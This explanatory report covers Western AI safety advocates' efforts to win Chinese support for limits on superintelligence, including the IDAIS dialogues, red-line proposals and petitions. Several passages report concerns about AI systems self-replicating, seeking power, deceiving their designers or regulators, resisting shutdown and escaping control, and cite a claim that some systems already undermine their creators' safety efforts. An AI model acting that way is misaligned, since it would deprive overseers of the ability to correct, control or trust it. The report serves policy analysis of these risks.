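# Western AI safety advocates and China: the effort to win Chinese support for limits on superintelligence

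## Who is asking China to support limits on superintelligence, and what limits do they want?

Since 2023, a loose group of Western scientists and campaigners has tried to win Chinese support for international limits on the most advanced artificial intelligence. They meet Chinese colleagues in private, collect signatures for open statements and appear with Chinese guests on public panels. They want China's support because many of the leading AI companies are Chinese or American, and a limit that applied in only one country would leave developers in the other free to continue.

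The advocates want limits on superintelligence, meaning AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. Several companies have said they intend to build it. The advocates mainly fear loss of control, when people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system. Since September 2026 the US government has used "Super Intelligence" as its name for AI in general, and President Trump used it that way at the United Nations that month, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). The advocates still use the term in its older, narrower sense.

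Two of the most prominent advocates are Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark. Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, won the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that has worked since 2014 on large-scale risks from technology. The Safe AI Forum, a non-profit that began as a project of the research group FAR.AI, organises the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which are meetings of Chinese and Western scientists. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* lists the founding members as Bengio, Stuart Russell of Berkeley and two Chinese computer scientists, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin. Diplomats call such meetings of unofficial experts Track II dialogue, and talks between governments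 Track I. Governments may use or ignore what the experts agree.

The advocates' demands differ a good deal in strength. A prohibition would forbid anyone to develop superintelligence until stated conditions are met. Red lines are narrower and would forbid particular capabilities or behaviours, such as self-replication without permission, in any AI system. A developer might respect every red line on a short list and still build superintelligence. Pacing means slowing frontier work in a coordinated way, without banning any of it.

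Tegmark's institute leads the campaign for a prohibition. Tegmark and Bengio have also signed a call for red lines, which the IDAIS scientists have worked on. Others support pacing AI development. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, is using Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI* to collect signatures for "a global slowdown through international agreements". Thousands of AI company employees have signed a letter asking Washington to support work on the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The letter is quoted in the Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI*, an article hostile to the idea.

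When UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked for "responsible pacing" in September 2026, the Future of Life Institute's chief executive welcomed the call but considered it too little. In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, Aguirre (2026) asked every country to license AI systems before development and again before release, and to halt recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that makes the next AI more capable. The institute's Pro-Human AI Declaration, which campaigners also circulate as *Say No To Reckless AI*, combines a prohibition on superintelligence with bans on systems that can self-replicate or resist shutdown.

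### The Statement on Superintelligence

The prohibition has its standard wording in the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, launched on 22 October 2025. Its signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", to remain until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and, as a separate condition, "strong public buy-in". (The institute's press page now carries the date 27 March 2026, but its newsletter and the news reports of the time put the launch in October.)

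More than 800 people had signed the statement when the first reports appeared. By the end of the month, almost 65,000 had signed, according to the newsletter *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*. The Future of Life Institute's page for the statement later showed 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō. The signatories include Bengio; Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks; Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist; and Susan Rice, Obama's national security adviser.

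The signatories disagree about how strong the demand is. In the institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), Tegmark says experts "want to ban" the race to superintelligence, while Russell says the proposal is not a ban or even a moratorium "in the usual sense" but a requirement for adequate safety measures. The statement allows both readings because it does not specify who would judge when scientists have reached consensus. It also does not specify whose public must consent, or what "public buy-in" would mean in China. The institute published a poll with the statement in which 64% of respondents wanted superintelligence to wait for scientific agreement that it is safe and controllable, but all the respondents were American.

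Asia Business Daily's *From AI Scholars to Far-Right Figures* named two signatories from China on the day the statement launched: Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua University in Beijing, and Zhang, a former president of the search company Baidu who now directs an AI institute at Tsinghua. Two other signatories are less certain. In April 2026, Zeng Yi, dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, spoke of the statement as something that he, Tegmark and Xue Lan, a scholar of science policy at Tsinghua, had backed together. This is good evidence that Zeng signed, but weaker evidence that Xue did, because it is only a passing remark by a colleague.

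The fifth name, "Peng Zhang", appears in the institute's newsletter among the AI company executives who signed, but the newsletter doesn't name his company. He is probably Zhang Peng, chief executive of Zhipu AI, a leading Chinese developer also known as Z.ai, though the name is common and the newsletter doesn't confirm it. If he did sign, he supported a ban on something he considers ill-defined. The Standard reported in *China's Zhipu AI says full artificial superintelligence unlikely by 2030* that, at the launch of his company's GLM-4.6 model, he called superintelligence too vague a concept to predict when it would arrive.

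### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

The weaker demand attracted more Chinese institutions. Two non-profits, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, manage the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which they launched during the UN General Assembly in September 2025. Mark Nitzberg of the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley is also an organiser. More than 300 prominent figures and 90 organisations have signed. Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Zeng and Xue signed, as did Z.ai, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, Zeng's institute and the Shanghai AI Research Institute. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also signed.

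| | Statement on extinction risk, May 2023 | Global Call for AI Red Lines, September 2025 | Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andrew Yao | not among the Chinese names reported at launch | signed | signed |
| Zhang Ya-Qin | signed | signed | signed |
| Zeng Yi | signed | signed | signed, by his own account |
| Xue Lan | not among the Chinese names reported at launch | signed | signed, by Zeng's account |
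| Zhang Peng | not among the Chinese names reported at launch | his company signed | probably signed |

The first column refers to a one-sentence warning from the Center for AI Safety that AI might cause human extinction. TechNode's *Leading experts warn of AI extinction risk backed by three Chinese researchers* (2023) lists Zhang Ya-Qin, Zeng and a third academic, Zhan Xianyuan, among the warning's first signatories. Zeng had already signed the Future of Life Institute's March 2023 letter calling for a pause in large AI experiments, according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from an American research institute. So the Chinese support on record comes largely from a handful of senior people who sign repeatedly. Xue chairs the national expert committee on AI governance and Zeng sits on it, but they signed as individuals, and their signatures do not commit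 the government that the committee advises.

The red lines call committed its signatories to fairly little, because the organisers endorse no particular red line and leave the definitions to scientists and diplomats. Their examples include a ban on giving AI authority over nuclear launches, a ban on systems that can replicate or significantly improve themselves without explicit human authorisation, and a "termination principle" against systems that people could not switch off immediately if they lost control of them. They also list a ban on using AI for mass surveillance and social scoring, and note that all 193 member states of UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, have already adopted it. China is one of those states, which suggests that a red line may constrain a government very little when nobody checks compliance. The organisers want verification and an independent body to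 oversee it, perhaps modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency.

A model that trains itself with its developer's permission would not break the sample red line on self-improvement, but it might well lead toward what the prohibition is meant to stop. In July 2026 Zhipu's founder, Tang Jie, set out a plan for research on artificial general intelligence that made "fully self-training" a technical priority, beside "extreme safety governance", according to TechNode's *Zhipu AI founder outlines Touch High plan for AGI research* (2026).

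The call is for governments to reach an agreement that is operational, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. The organisers plan for less by that date, either a General Assembly resolution that welcomes red lines and invites negotiations or a joint statement by willing ministers that opens talks on a treaty. They report six workshops in five countries in the first six months and contact with diplomats from more than twenty countries. They list Britain, Brazil, India, Singapore, Japan, Canada, Denmark and the European Union as participating governments, but not China or the United States.

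By early December 2026 the target was very unlikely to be met. There had been some progress in the autumn. Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, asked for agreed international red lines (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*), and the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible oversight body (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). But Trump dismissed any "globalist scheme" for controlling the technology in his speech to the General Assembly, Global Times reported. On 23 November Guterres was still asking member states to develop a framework for managing AI risks, and he gave them a year to do it (Xinhua, 2026, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*; Euronews, 2026, *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards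 within a year*). On that schedule the framework would be ready in late 2027, and it would not have to include red lines.

### The Sanders panel

The effort reached a wide American audience in the spring of 2026, when Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont invited four academics to discuss AI at the Capitol. The Western speakers were Tegmark and David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Montreal. Xue and Zeng joined by video from China. Sources give the date as 29 or 30 April, probably because it was Wednesday evening, the 29th, in Washington and seven o'clock on Thursday morning in China. Axios' *Sanders splits with Washington on AI arms race with China* (2026) described the event as a break with the view, common to both American parties, that the United States and China are in a race.

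Sanders began by asking whether Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20% chance that AI wipes out humanity was exaggerated. Tegmark thought it too low for a world without regulation, and Krueger put the risk above 50% if governments do nothing. Zeng gave no number. According to the transcript in Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation*, he said there was no scientific evidence that superintelligence can be kept safe enough to avoid catastrophe, and no practical engineering method for doing so. He added that present systems are already dangerous because people credit them with an understanding they lack. He also argued from the theorems of Gödel and Turing that AI with a mathematical guarantee of complete safety may be impossible, so the realistic aim is to maximise safety before going further. That inference is weaker than he suggested, because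 Turing showed that no general procedure can settle certain questions for every program, but proofs about particular programs are still possible.

Sanders then read Zeng one of Zeng's own earlier remarks, that a future superintelligence may see humans as humans see ants. Zeng was more hopeful than the other speakers, and respectfully disagreed with Krueger about where things were heading. He said a superintelligence "could also be super altruistic", with compassion and moral intuition of its own, and that people should prepare for a "symbiotic society" of humans, AI minds and other animals by learning to treat weaker species better. He objected to AI's current design, but told Sanders he was not saying that "we shouldn't have powerful AI".

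Zeng had made much the same case in February, in an interview with a *People's Daily* commentator that *China Daily* excerpted (Jin 2026, *Superintelligence development*). He described superintelligence as a "life-like entity" with its own consciousness, whereas the Future of Life Institute's definition mentions only performance on cognitive tasks. He hoped that such an entity would develop empathy and altruism by itself, because values and rules imposed from outside would probably not be enough. He concluded that it is better "to slow down a bit" than to rush into an irreversible situation.

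Zeng evidently sees no conflict between these views and a temporary prohibition, but they could cause disagreement over when to lift it. The statement's first condition requires that superintelligence be controllable, whereas Zeng's altruistic machine would be safe because of its character, whether or not anyone could still control it. Several of the Western signatories would be content never to build superintelligence, which the historian Yuval Noah Harari called "completely unnecessary" in the institute's press release. Zeng, however, wants to reach it in an orderly way. "Slow down a bit" is also closer to pacing than to a ban, so his signature is weaker evidence of Chinese support for a lasting prohibition than it first appears.

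Xue said international efforts so far had been fragmented and not very effective for three reasons: the risks are uncertain, technology moves faster than governance, and geopolitics keeps the major AI powers from designing guardrails together. He rejected the idea of a two-country race because, he said, a disruptive innovation from elsewhere could overturn the present order. He proposed that the United States and China find "safe zones" where their interests coincide, starting with safety standards, technology and protocols, because "if one country is not safe, all of us are not safe". He also wanted the two countries to help poorer ones gain access to AI.

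The reaction in Washington was harsh. Pekingnology collected several of the attacks, including a *Washington Post* editorial that dismissed Sanders's hopes of working with China on AI as a dangerous "fantasy". Fox News reported that he was drawing scrutiny for "cozying up to Chinese AI governance officials" while supporting policies that critics said could slow American AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the real threat to AI safety was "letting any nation other than the United States set the global standard". In a *Wall Street Journal* opinion newsletter, Butler's *Bernie the Dupe* called Sanders "China's useful AI idiot".

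Much of this is abuse, but Bessent's remark contains an argument. If safety depends on who writes the rules, American leadership is itself the safety policy, and talks with Beijing put that leadership at risk. The panel answered that some dangers do not depend on who leads. An AI system that escapes its developers threatens both countries whichever one built it, as a pandemic does, and rivals have cooperated before on nuclear weapons. Responsible Statecraft's *Sanders urges cooperation with China to avert AI apocalypse* quotes Sanders warning that continued competition could lead humanity to "lose control" of the technology.

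The panel's answer works better for some of the advocates' demands than for others. Two rivals can share test methods, or agree to keep AI away from nuclear launch decisions, without either giving up its competitive position. But a prohibition on superintelligence would stop the leading companies from building what they are competing to build. Xue's "safe zones" cover the first kind of cooperation but do not obviously cover a prohibition.

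Sanders's next request was modest. On 11 May, before Trump met the Chinese leader Xi Jinping, *Sanders Statement on Upcoming U.S.-China AI Talks* urged the two presidents to let top scientists share technical information and develop "AI redlines" about dangerous behaviour. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reported that in November, after the presidents met again, Bessent announced that the two had agreed humans should stay involved in military decisions. Such an agreement resembles a red line but leaves both countries free to build superintelligence.

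## What have the meetings of Chinese and Western AI scientists agreed?

There have been five IDAIS meetings so far, and each has ended with a joint statement. At the second, in Beijing, Chinese and Western scientists signed a list of five red lines, eighteen months before campaigners took their own call for red lines to the United Nations.

Bengio, Yao, Stuart Russell and Zhang Ya-Qin convened the first International Dialogue on AI Safety in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford, shortly before the British government's AI Safety Summit. They wanted to build a shared understanding of the risks, inform talks between governments and prepare for further cooperation, according to FAR.AI's *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023). Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk, who helped develop the meeting, later founded the Safe AI Forum. The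 forum takes no money from corporate AI labs, according to the organisers' page *International Dialogues on AI Safety*.

| Date | Place | Subject | Main demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Ditchley Park, near Oxford | Extreme risks from advanced AI | Registration of powerful models, and shutdown of any that cross a red line |
| March 2024 | Beijing | Red lines | Five red lines, with access to world markets as the incentive |
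| September 2024 | Venice | Enforcement of the red lines | Proof of safety before deployment, emergency plans and research on verification |
| July 2025 | Shanghai | Deception and loss of control | Verifiable global red lines and an international body |
| 17–19 April 2026 | London | Cyberattacks and biological misuse by non-state actors | Testing before release, and delay where a model is too dangerous |

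A meeting lasts two to four days and has a local partner. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which is state-funded, co-hosted the Beijing meeting about limits on AI. *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023) describes the academy as a quasi-government organisation and a leading developer of frontier models.

On the first day in Beijing, the scientists compared research agendas and possible regulations, then wrote a statement based on the discussion. On the second day they presented it to senior Chinese officials and company heads, including Kai-Fu Lee, founder of the AI company 01.AI. FAR.AI reported in *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024) that the officials "expressed enthusiasm", but it named none of them and had an interest in reporting a warm reception. In Venice the scientists also wrote their text before presenting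 it to policymakers, including Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland.

After the Shanghai meeting, the scientists again met senior officials and technology executives. Around the same time, Hinton and Yao met Chen Jining, Shanghai's party secretary and one of the 24 members of the Politburo, according to the *Special Edition* (2025) by Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation. Concordia AI thinks Hinton probably raised the risk of losing control of AI with the officials he met on that trip, though the official summaries don't specify which risks they discussed. The scientists reach powerful people, but there is little public evidence of what those people think of the proposals.

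### Red lines and how to enforce them

The Ditchley signatories had asked for red lines without listing any. They wanted governments to register every model above a capability threshold, including open-source copies, and to order the immediate shutdown of any system that crossed a line, along with all its copies. Developers of the most advanced models would have to convince regulators, during training and before deployment, that their systems would stay within the lines. *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), published by CHAI, Russell's research centre at Berkeley, includes the statement in both English and Chinese. The Chinese version is firmer, stating that AI will pose an existential risk in the coming decades, where the English has "may pose".

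Five months later the scientists supplied a list, which they called non-exhaustive, in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024):

- No AI system should be capable of replicating or upgrading itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". The line covers exact copies and also new systems of similar or greater ability.
- No AI system should act to "unduly increase its power and influence".
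- No AI system should "substantially increase" anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions.
- No AI system should be able to carry out cyberattacks autonomously that cause "serious financial losses or equivalent harm".
- No AI system should be able to "consistently" mislead its designers or regulators about how likely or able it is to cross the other four lines.

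The lines on replication, cyberattacks and deception limit what a system is able to do, so a developer could in principle test for a breach before release. The line on power seeking limits what a system does, and somebody would have to decide which gains in influence are undue. Deception is probably the hardest to test for, because a system able to deceive could also mislead its testers.

The words "and assistance" make the first red line stricter than the sample red line in the later UN campaign, which requires only human authorisation. A developer who let a model train its successor unattended would have approved the work but not assisted in it. Tang Jie of Zhipu AI signed the Venice statement, which builds on these red lines, and has since made self-training models a priority.

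To enforce the lines, the Beijing signatories proposed that each country register large models and training runs. Only countries whose rules passed an international audit would have access to global markets, and developers would carry the burden of proof. The signatories also repeated the Ditchley request that AI developers and government funders spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

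The Venice meeting covered enforcement in more detail. Under IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), a developer whose model passed an early-warning threshold would have to submit a safety case, a quantitative argument strong enough to convince scientists that the design is safe. States could require independent experts to approve it before the developer trained the model further. The scientists also wanted research on verification, including audits, software records and mechanisms built into AI chips, so that states could eventually check one another's claims. They urged governments to cooperate on safety and keep it separate from their competition over capabilities.

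Two versions of the Venice text are in circulation, and they differ on money. Gardels's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, in Noema magazine, reproduces a version that keeps the target of a third of AI research and development. The version in the AGORA archive of AI policy documents has "a significant fraction" instead.

In Shanghai the scientists turned to deception by AI systems. They wrote that some systems already show "the capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts". Concordia AI, whose chief executive, Brian Tse, was a signatory, pointed out that earlier statements had mostly placed such risks in the future. The scientists asked governments to require safety evaluations and monitoring from developers, and called for research on systems that are safe by design. They also wanted "Global Verifiable Red Lines", with an international body to coordinate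 standards and verification. The UN campaign made a very similar request two months later.

### The turn to misuse in London

The London signatories focused on people who would use AI to do harm. Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) contains both versions of their statement. The signatories expected "non-state actors with minimal capacity" to gain some of the cyberattack capabilities of states within a year. They thought some damage was already likely because preparation had lagged. They expected biological misuse to follow more slowly. They mentioned loss of control only in the final paragraph, among the "broader set of risks ahead".

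On cyberattacks, the signatories asked governments and developers to agree on capability thresholds that would trigger testing before deployment and a delayed release. They wanted a legal compact for this because they thought voluntary commitments alone would not be enough. The delays could be temporary, and they matter most for open-weight models because their release can't be reversed. Such delays would be a significant concession for the many Chinese developers who publish their models' weights. On biology, the signatories suggested removing the most dangerous knowledge from the training data of open-weight models, but acknowledged that this would only slow its spread.

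The London statement doesn't contain the phrase "red lines". The fourth red line the scientists had set in Beijing two years earlier was that no system should be able to carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks autonomously. By April 2026 they reported that some frontier systems could execute offensive operations that used to take specialists weeks, and could find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and browser. Such systems were close to crossing the Beijing line, if they had not already crossed it. The signatories asked developers to verify users' identities and give trusted defenders early access, but they did not ask anyone to shut the systems down, as the Ditchley text would have required after a breach. Their requests are sensible given that the capability already exists, but they are a retreat from the earlier position that it should be forbidden.

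The change of subject probably made agreement easier, since each government can act against criminals and terrorists without giving up anything it is building for itself. A separate Track II dialogue on AI and national security has come to similar topics. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), R. David Edelman, a participant for seven years, discusses the two sides' shared concern about AI-enabled cyber and biological risks.

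The English and Chinese versions define non-state actors differently, which leaves room for disagreement. The English footnote defines them as individuals, criminal groups and other "non-governmental entities" with the intent and capacity to misuse AI. The Chinese footnote defines them as actors without government authorisation. A private hacking group working for a state would arguably fall under the English definition but not the Chinese one.

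None of the Ditchley, Beijing, Venice or London texts calls for a prohibition on superintelligence, and neither the organisers' summary of the Shanghai text nor Concordia AI's mentions one. The Venice signatories came closest, writing that in the longer term states should develop a regime "to prevent the development of models that could pose global catastrophic risks". A government could read that as covering superintelligence until someone shows it to be safe, but the signatories defined the forbidden models by their danger rather than their intelligence. FAR.AI's announcement of the Beijing red lines refers to "prohibiting the development" of systems that would cross one of the five lines, which some readers may have taken for a broader ban.

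A Chinese scientist's signature on an IDAIS statement is not evidence that they support the Statement on Superintelligence, although Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin signed both.

### Who signed

Most signatories are academics. IDAIS has published lists of signatories for its first four meetings. People from Chinese institutions were four of the 19 signatories at Ditchley and nearly half of the 32 in Shanghai. Some signatories are organisers of the meetings, including three Safe AI Forum staff members who signed in Shanghai. Tsinghua's account of the London meeting lists the four founders as signatories.

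Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister and ambassador to Britain, is the most politically experienced Chinese participant. She and Xue Lan both signed the statements from Beijing, Venice and Shanghai. Wei Kai, who directs the AI institute at the state-affiliated China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), and his colleague Hu Naying signed the Shanghai statement. CAICT evaluates AI systems, helps write standards and advises on policy, so its staff are closer to Chinese rule-making than most professors are, although Wei and Hu too signed as individuals.

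Chinese companies have taken part less steadily. Zhang Peng, Zhipu AI's chief executive, and Li Hang, head of research at TikTok's owner, ByteDance, signed the Beijing red lines. Tang Jie first signed in Venice. Nobody from Zhipu or ByteDance signed in Shanghai, where the Chinese developer represented was StepFun, a start-up whose co-founder Zhu Yibo signed. Nobody from DeepSeek, Alibaba or Moonshot, three of China's most important developers, signed any of the first four statements. On the Western side, Sam Bowman of Anthropic signed in Venice and Shanghai, but nobody from OpenAI or Google DeepMind appears among the signatories.

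Tegmark signed the Ditchley and Shanghai statements but not the Beijing or Venice ones. Three months after Shanghai, his institute launched its call for a prohibition, a stronger demand than the one he and his Chinese colleagues had just accepted.

### The Pugwash comparison

Supporters often compare IDAIS with the Pugwash conferences. In 1955 Albert Einstein and the philosopher Bertrand Russell appealed to scientists of East and West to meet and discuss the danger of nuclear weapons, and about thirty did so in 1957 at Pugwash, Nova Scotia. Gardels credits the conferences with influencing the chemical and biological weapons conventions, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Partial Test Ban Treaty. The conferences shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995.

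IDAIS resembles Pugwash in one respect that its critics tend to miss. Soviet scientists at Pugwash had closer ties to their government than the Americans had to theirs, as Guest and colleagues note, and the talks were useful anyway. But the nuclear treaties that followed were partial. The 1963 test ban still allowed underground tests because the two sides could not agree on inspections, and none of the nuclear treaties Gardels lists required the superpowers to give up their arsenals. The Biological Weapons Convention did ban a whole class of weapons, but it had no means of verification, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret programme in breach of it. This history is more encouraging for red lines that can be checked than for a prohibition on superintelligence, and it supports the Venice scientists' emphasis on verification.

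The comparison is weaker on two other points. Governments owned the bombs and could give them up by treaty, whereas private companies build most advanced AI. Time is also shorter. Six years passed between the first Pugwash meeting and the test ban, but the London signatories were warning about the next twelve months.

### What unofficial talks can achieve

The agreements reached in these dialogues are not binding, and the participants are not a representative sample of opinion in either country. Organisers choose them partly because they are likely to agree. Guest and colleagues recommend this approach, advising organisers to invite people who will engage constructively, such as those keen to work with others on AI safety. A consensus among such people is weak evidence of what Chinese AI researchers in general think, and even weaker evidence of the Chinese government's views.

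But the talks are meant to influence opinion, and a friendly sample may be enough for that. Guest and colleagues expect two main benefits. Participants may take better-informed concerns back to their institutions, and they may form relationships that make official cooperation easier later. Publishing a statement can also help. Developers or officials in each country may hold back safety measures if they believe the other country will ignore safety, and a statement signed by respected people on both sides gives them some reason to reconsider. Their report draws on past dialogues and on research about Track II diplomacy, but Heide, one of its three authors, went on to run the dialogues it recommends.

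The report warns that talks can spread knowledge of how to build more powerful systems, and that outsiders may see the participants as dealing improperly with an adversary, which is more or less what happened to Sanders. It adds that Chinese participants may be less free to say what they think. The report advises participants to learn the limits of one another's influence, so that they still trust each other when someone's employer does the opposite of what that person signed.

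There is some evidence that the statements have reached policymakers. According to *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), Zhang Ya-Qin, a founder of the series, said after Venice that many governments, "including China", had used them as a reference in making policy. He named no particular policy. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, lists the first two statements among its references, which shows little more than that officials have read them. Conditions have meanwhile become less favourable. In an interview with the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance (2026) at Fudan University, Saad Siddiqui of the Safe AI Forum said that binding regulation of companies had slowed over the past year and that enthusiasm for AI safety summits had faded.

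The closest the meetings have come to a result was in September 2026, when the American and Chinese governments agreed to hold an official dialogue on AI and to open a channel for communicating about incidents. The Venice signatories had asked for incident reporting and joint contingency plans two years earlier. No public evidence links their request to the agreement, and governments have set up crisis lines for other dangers without prompting from scientists. The agreement also set no limits on AI. Lee (2026) observed in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* that neither side agreed to slow anything down.

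## Why do the advocates think China's leaders would accept limits?

Tegmark argues that the Chinese Communist Party wants to keep ruling China, and that an AI system nobody could control would end its rule. He therefore expects China's leaders to accept limits to protect themselves, and he thinks the US government would do the same if it understood the danger.

### Tegmark's argument from self-interest

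In a 2024 essay, Tegmark argued against an "AGI entente", a strategy in which the United States and its allies build artificial general intelligence (AGI) before China and use it to stay ahead. AGI usually means AI that can match or outdo people at most intellectual work. Tegmark used a stricter definition in an interview with Davies, *Elon Musk could calm the AI arms race*, where he described AGI as AI that can do every human job. Those jobs include building better AI, so AGI in his sense would probably lead to superintelligence before long.

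Tegmark's first premise is that the world is "much closer to building AGI than figuring out how to control it", as he said in CNBC's *China's AI balancing act*. If so, the country that wins the race would lose power to its own creation, which is why he calls it a "suicide race". Neither Washington nor Beijing wants to give up power, so each has a reason to stop its own companies from building such a system, and Tegmark expects them to do it through national safety standards. He told CNBC that Beijing would have this reason even if the United States did not exist.

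In this account, international agreement comes last, after both governments have restrained their own companies. They will then start to worry that somebody else, such as North Korea, might build AGI, and will press other countries to join a moratorium. In arms control, rivals usually negotiate first and then restrain themselves as part of the deal. Tegmark wrote in his essay that it was a mistake to think either country would hold back only because of a treaty.

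To explain why neither government had yet done what its interests required, he said that leaders had not understood the payoffs, and he blamed a well-funded disinformation campaign like the tobacco industry's. This makes his theory hard to test, since he can say that any government that keeps building superintelligence has not yet understood the payoffs.

Officials who expect engineers to solve the control problem could want both AGI and continued Party rule. Kendra Schaefer, a partner at the consultancy Trivium China, told CNBC that she would not count on China to limit its AI out of fear for the Party, because similar predictions about the internet had all proved false. She expects China to try to dominate AGI while restricting what it may do inside the country. The comparison with the internet doesn't refute Tegmark's argument, which is about a technology that would escape its regulators'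 control. But it may reflect what Chinese officials believe, since they have already controlled one technology that outsiders expected to weaken them.

### The story from Elon Musk

Tegmark supports his argument with a story he heard from Musk. He told CNBC that in early 2023 Musk told Chinese officials at a high-level meeting that if anyone built AGI, the superintelligence would control China instead of the Communist Party. Some of the officials "really hadn't thought about that" and reacted strongly. Less than a month later, according to Tegmark, China issued its first AI regulations.

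CNBC asked China's foreign ministry and Tesla about the meeting, and reported no confirmation from either. Tegmark's account of the regulation is wrong. China had already regulated recommendation algorithms in 2021 and deepfakes in 2022, according to *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. The 2023 rules on generative AI mainly aimed to keep politically sensitive content out of chatbots' answers. The final version, issued in July, was also less restrictive than the draft, which would be surprising if officials had just learned that AI might depose them.

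If Musk described the meeting accurately, some officials took the idea seriously when they heard it. That is encouraging for people who go to Beijing to explain it, but it doesn't show that the idea changed policy.

There is better evidence that the Party connects AI with its own survival. In September 2026 the state security minister, Chen Yixin, warned that AI could be an immediate risk to the Party's grip on power, according to The News International's *China’s spy chief reveals growing fears over AI’s impact on communist party rule* (2026). But *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, describes an article of 13 September in which Chen wrote that advanced US models such as Anthropic's Mythos could seriously endanger China's critical infrastructure. Tegmark is probably right about how much the Party cares about control,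 but that concern can also lead China to race, because a government that fears its rival's AI has a reason to catch up.

### Bengio's different approach

Bengio's work with Chinese scientists doesn't depend on Tegmark's theory. He led the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence on AI risks. Singer and colleagues note that its advisers included Zeng Yi and Zhang Ya-Qin. That report and the IDAIS meetings are based on the assumption that experts from both countries can agree about the risks and make the same requests of their governments. The IDAIS scientists also want audits and verification, which would be less necessary if they expected each government to restrain itself unprompted.

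Bengio also disagrees with Fu Ying, one of the most influential Chinese participants, about limits on open-source models, which would affect Chinese companies directly. He has warned that publishing ever more powerful models could lead to catastrophe. Singer and colleagues report that Fu answered him in a newspaper article in February 2025. She accepted that open-source models may be easier to misuse, but argued that their openness makes problems easier to find.

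### A worked example

An example with invented numbers shows how much shared fear of losing control would, by itself, discourage a race. Two countries each decide whether to race for superintelligence or refrain. Building it first is worth 10, and coming second is worth −5. If both refrain, each gets 4. If anyone builds it, people lose control with probability p, and losing control subtracts 100 from each country's payoff. If both race, each is equally likely to come first, and p is the same as if only one raced.

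If the other country refrains, refraining is worth 4 and racing is worth 10(1 − p) − 100p on average, or 10 − 110p. Racing becomes the worse choice once p exceeds about 5.5%.

If the other country races, the risk of disaster is p whether or not this country races too. Refraining is worth −5(1 − p) − 100p. Racing is worth 2.5(1 − p) − 100p, where 2.5 is the average of the payoffs for coming first and second. Racing is therefore better by 7.5(1 − p), which is above zero for every p below 1.

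These are the payoffs to one country when p is 10%:

| | The other country refrains | The other country races |
|---|---|---|
| **It refrains** | 4 | −14.5 |
| **It races** | −1 | −7.75 |

Neither country gains by racing if the other refrains, or by stopping alone if the other races, although two racing countries would both be much better off if they stopped together. Game theorists call this an assurance game, because each side's best choice depends on what it expects of the other. At a p of 6%, a government should refrain only if it thinks the other is at least about 92% likely to do so. The threshold falls to 57% at a p of 10%, and to about 27% at 20%. So a more fearful government needs less assurance that the other will refrain, but it still needs some.

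Tegmark's claim that each country would hold back whatever the other did also assumes that a second project adds a lot to the danger. If each project had an independent 10% chance of escaping control, the chance that at least one would escape would be 19%. Racing against a rival who also races would then be worth about −17, which is worse than the −14.5 for refraining. Independence is doubtful, though, because Chinese and American developers use similar methods and their systems might well fail for the same reasons.

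### What Chinese leaders and officials have said

The most convenient collection of Chinese statements is the memo by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which supports a halt to developing superintelligence. MIRI chose quotations that show a Chinese desire to cooperate, so the memo is useful for learning what people said, but not for judging how typical their remarks are.

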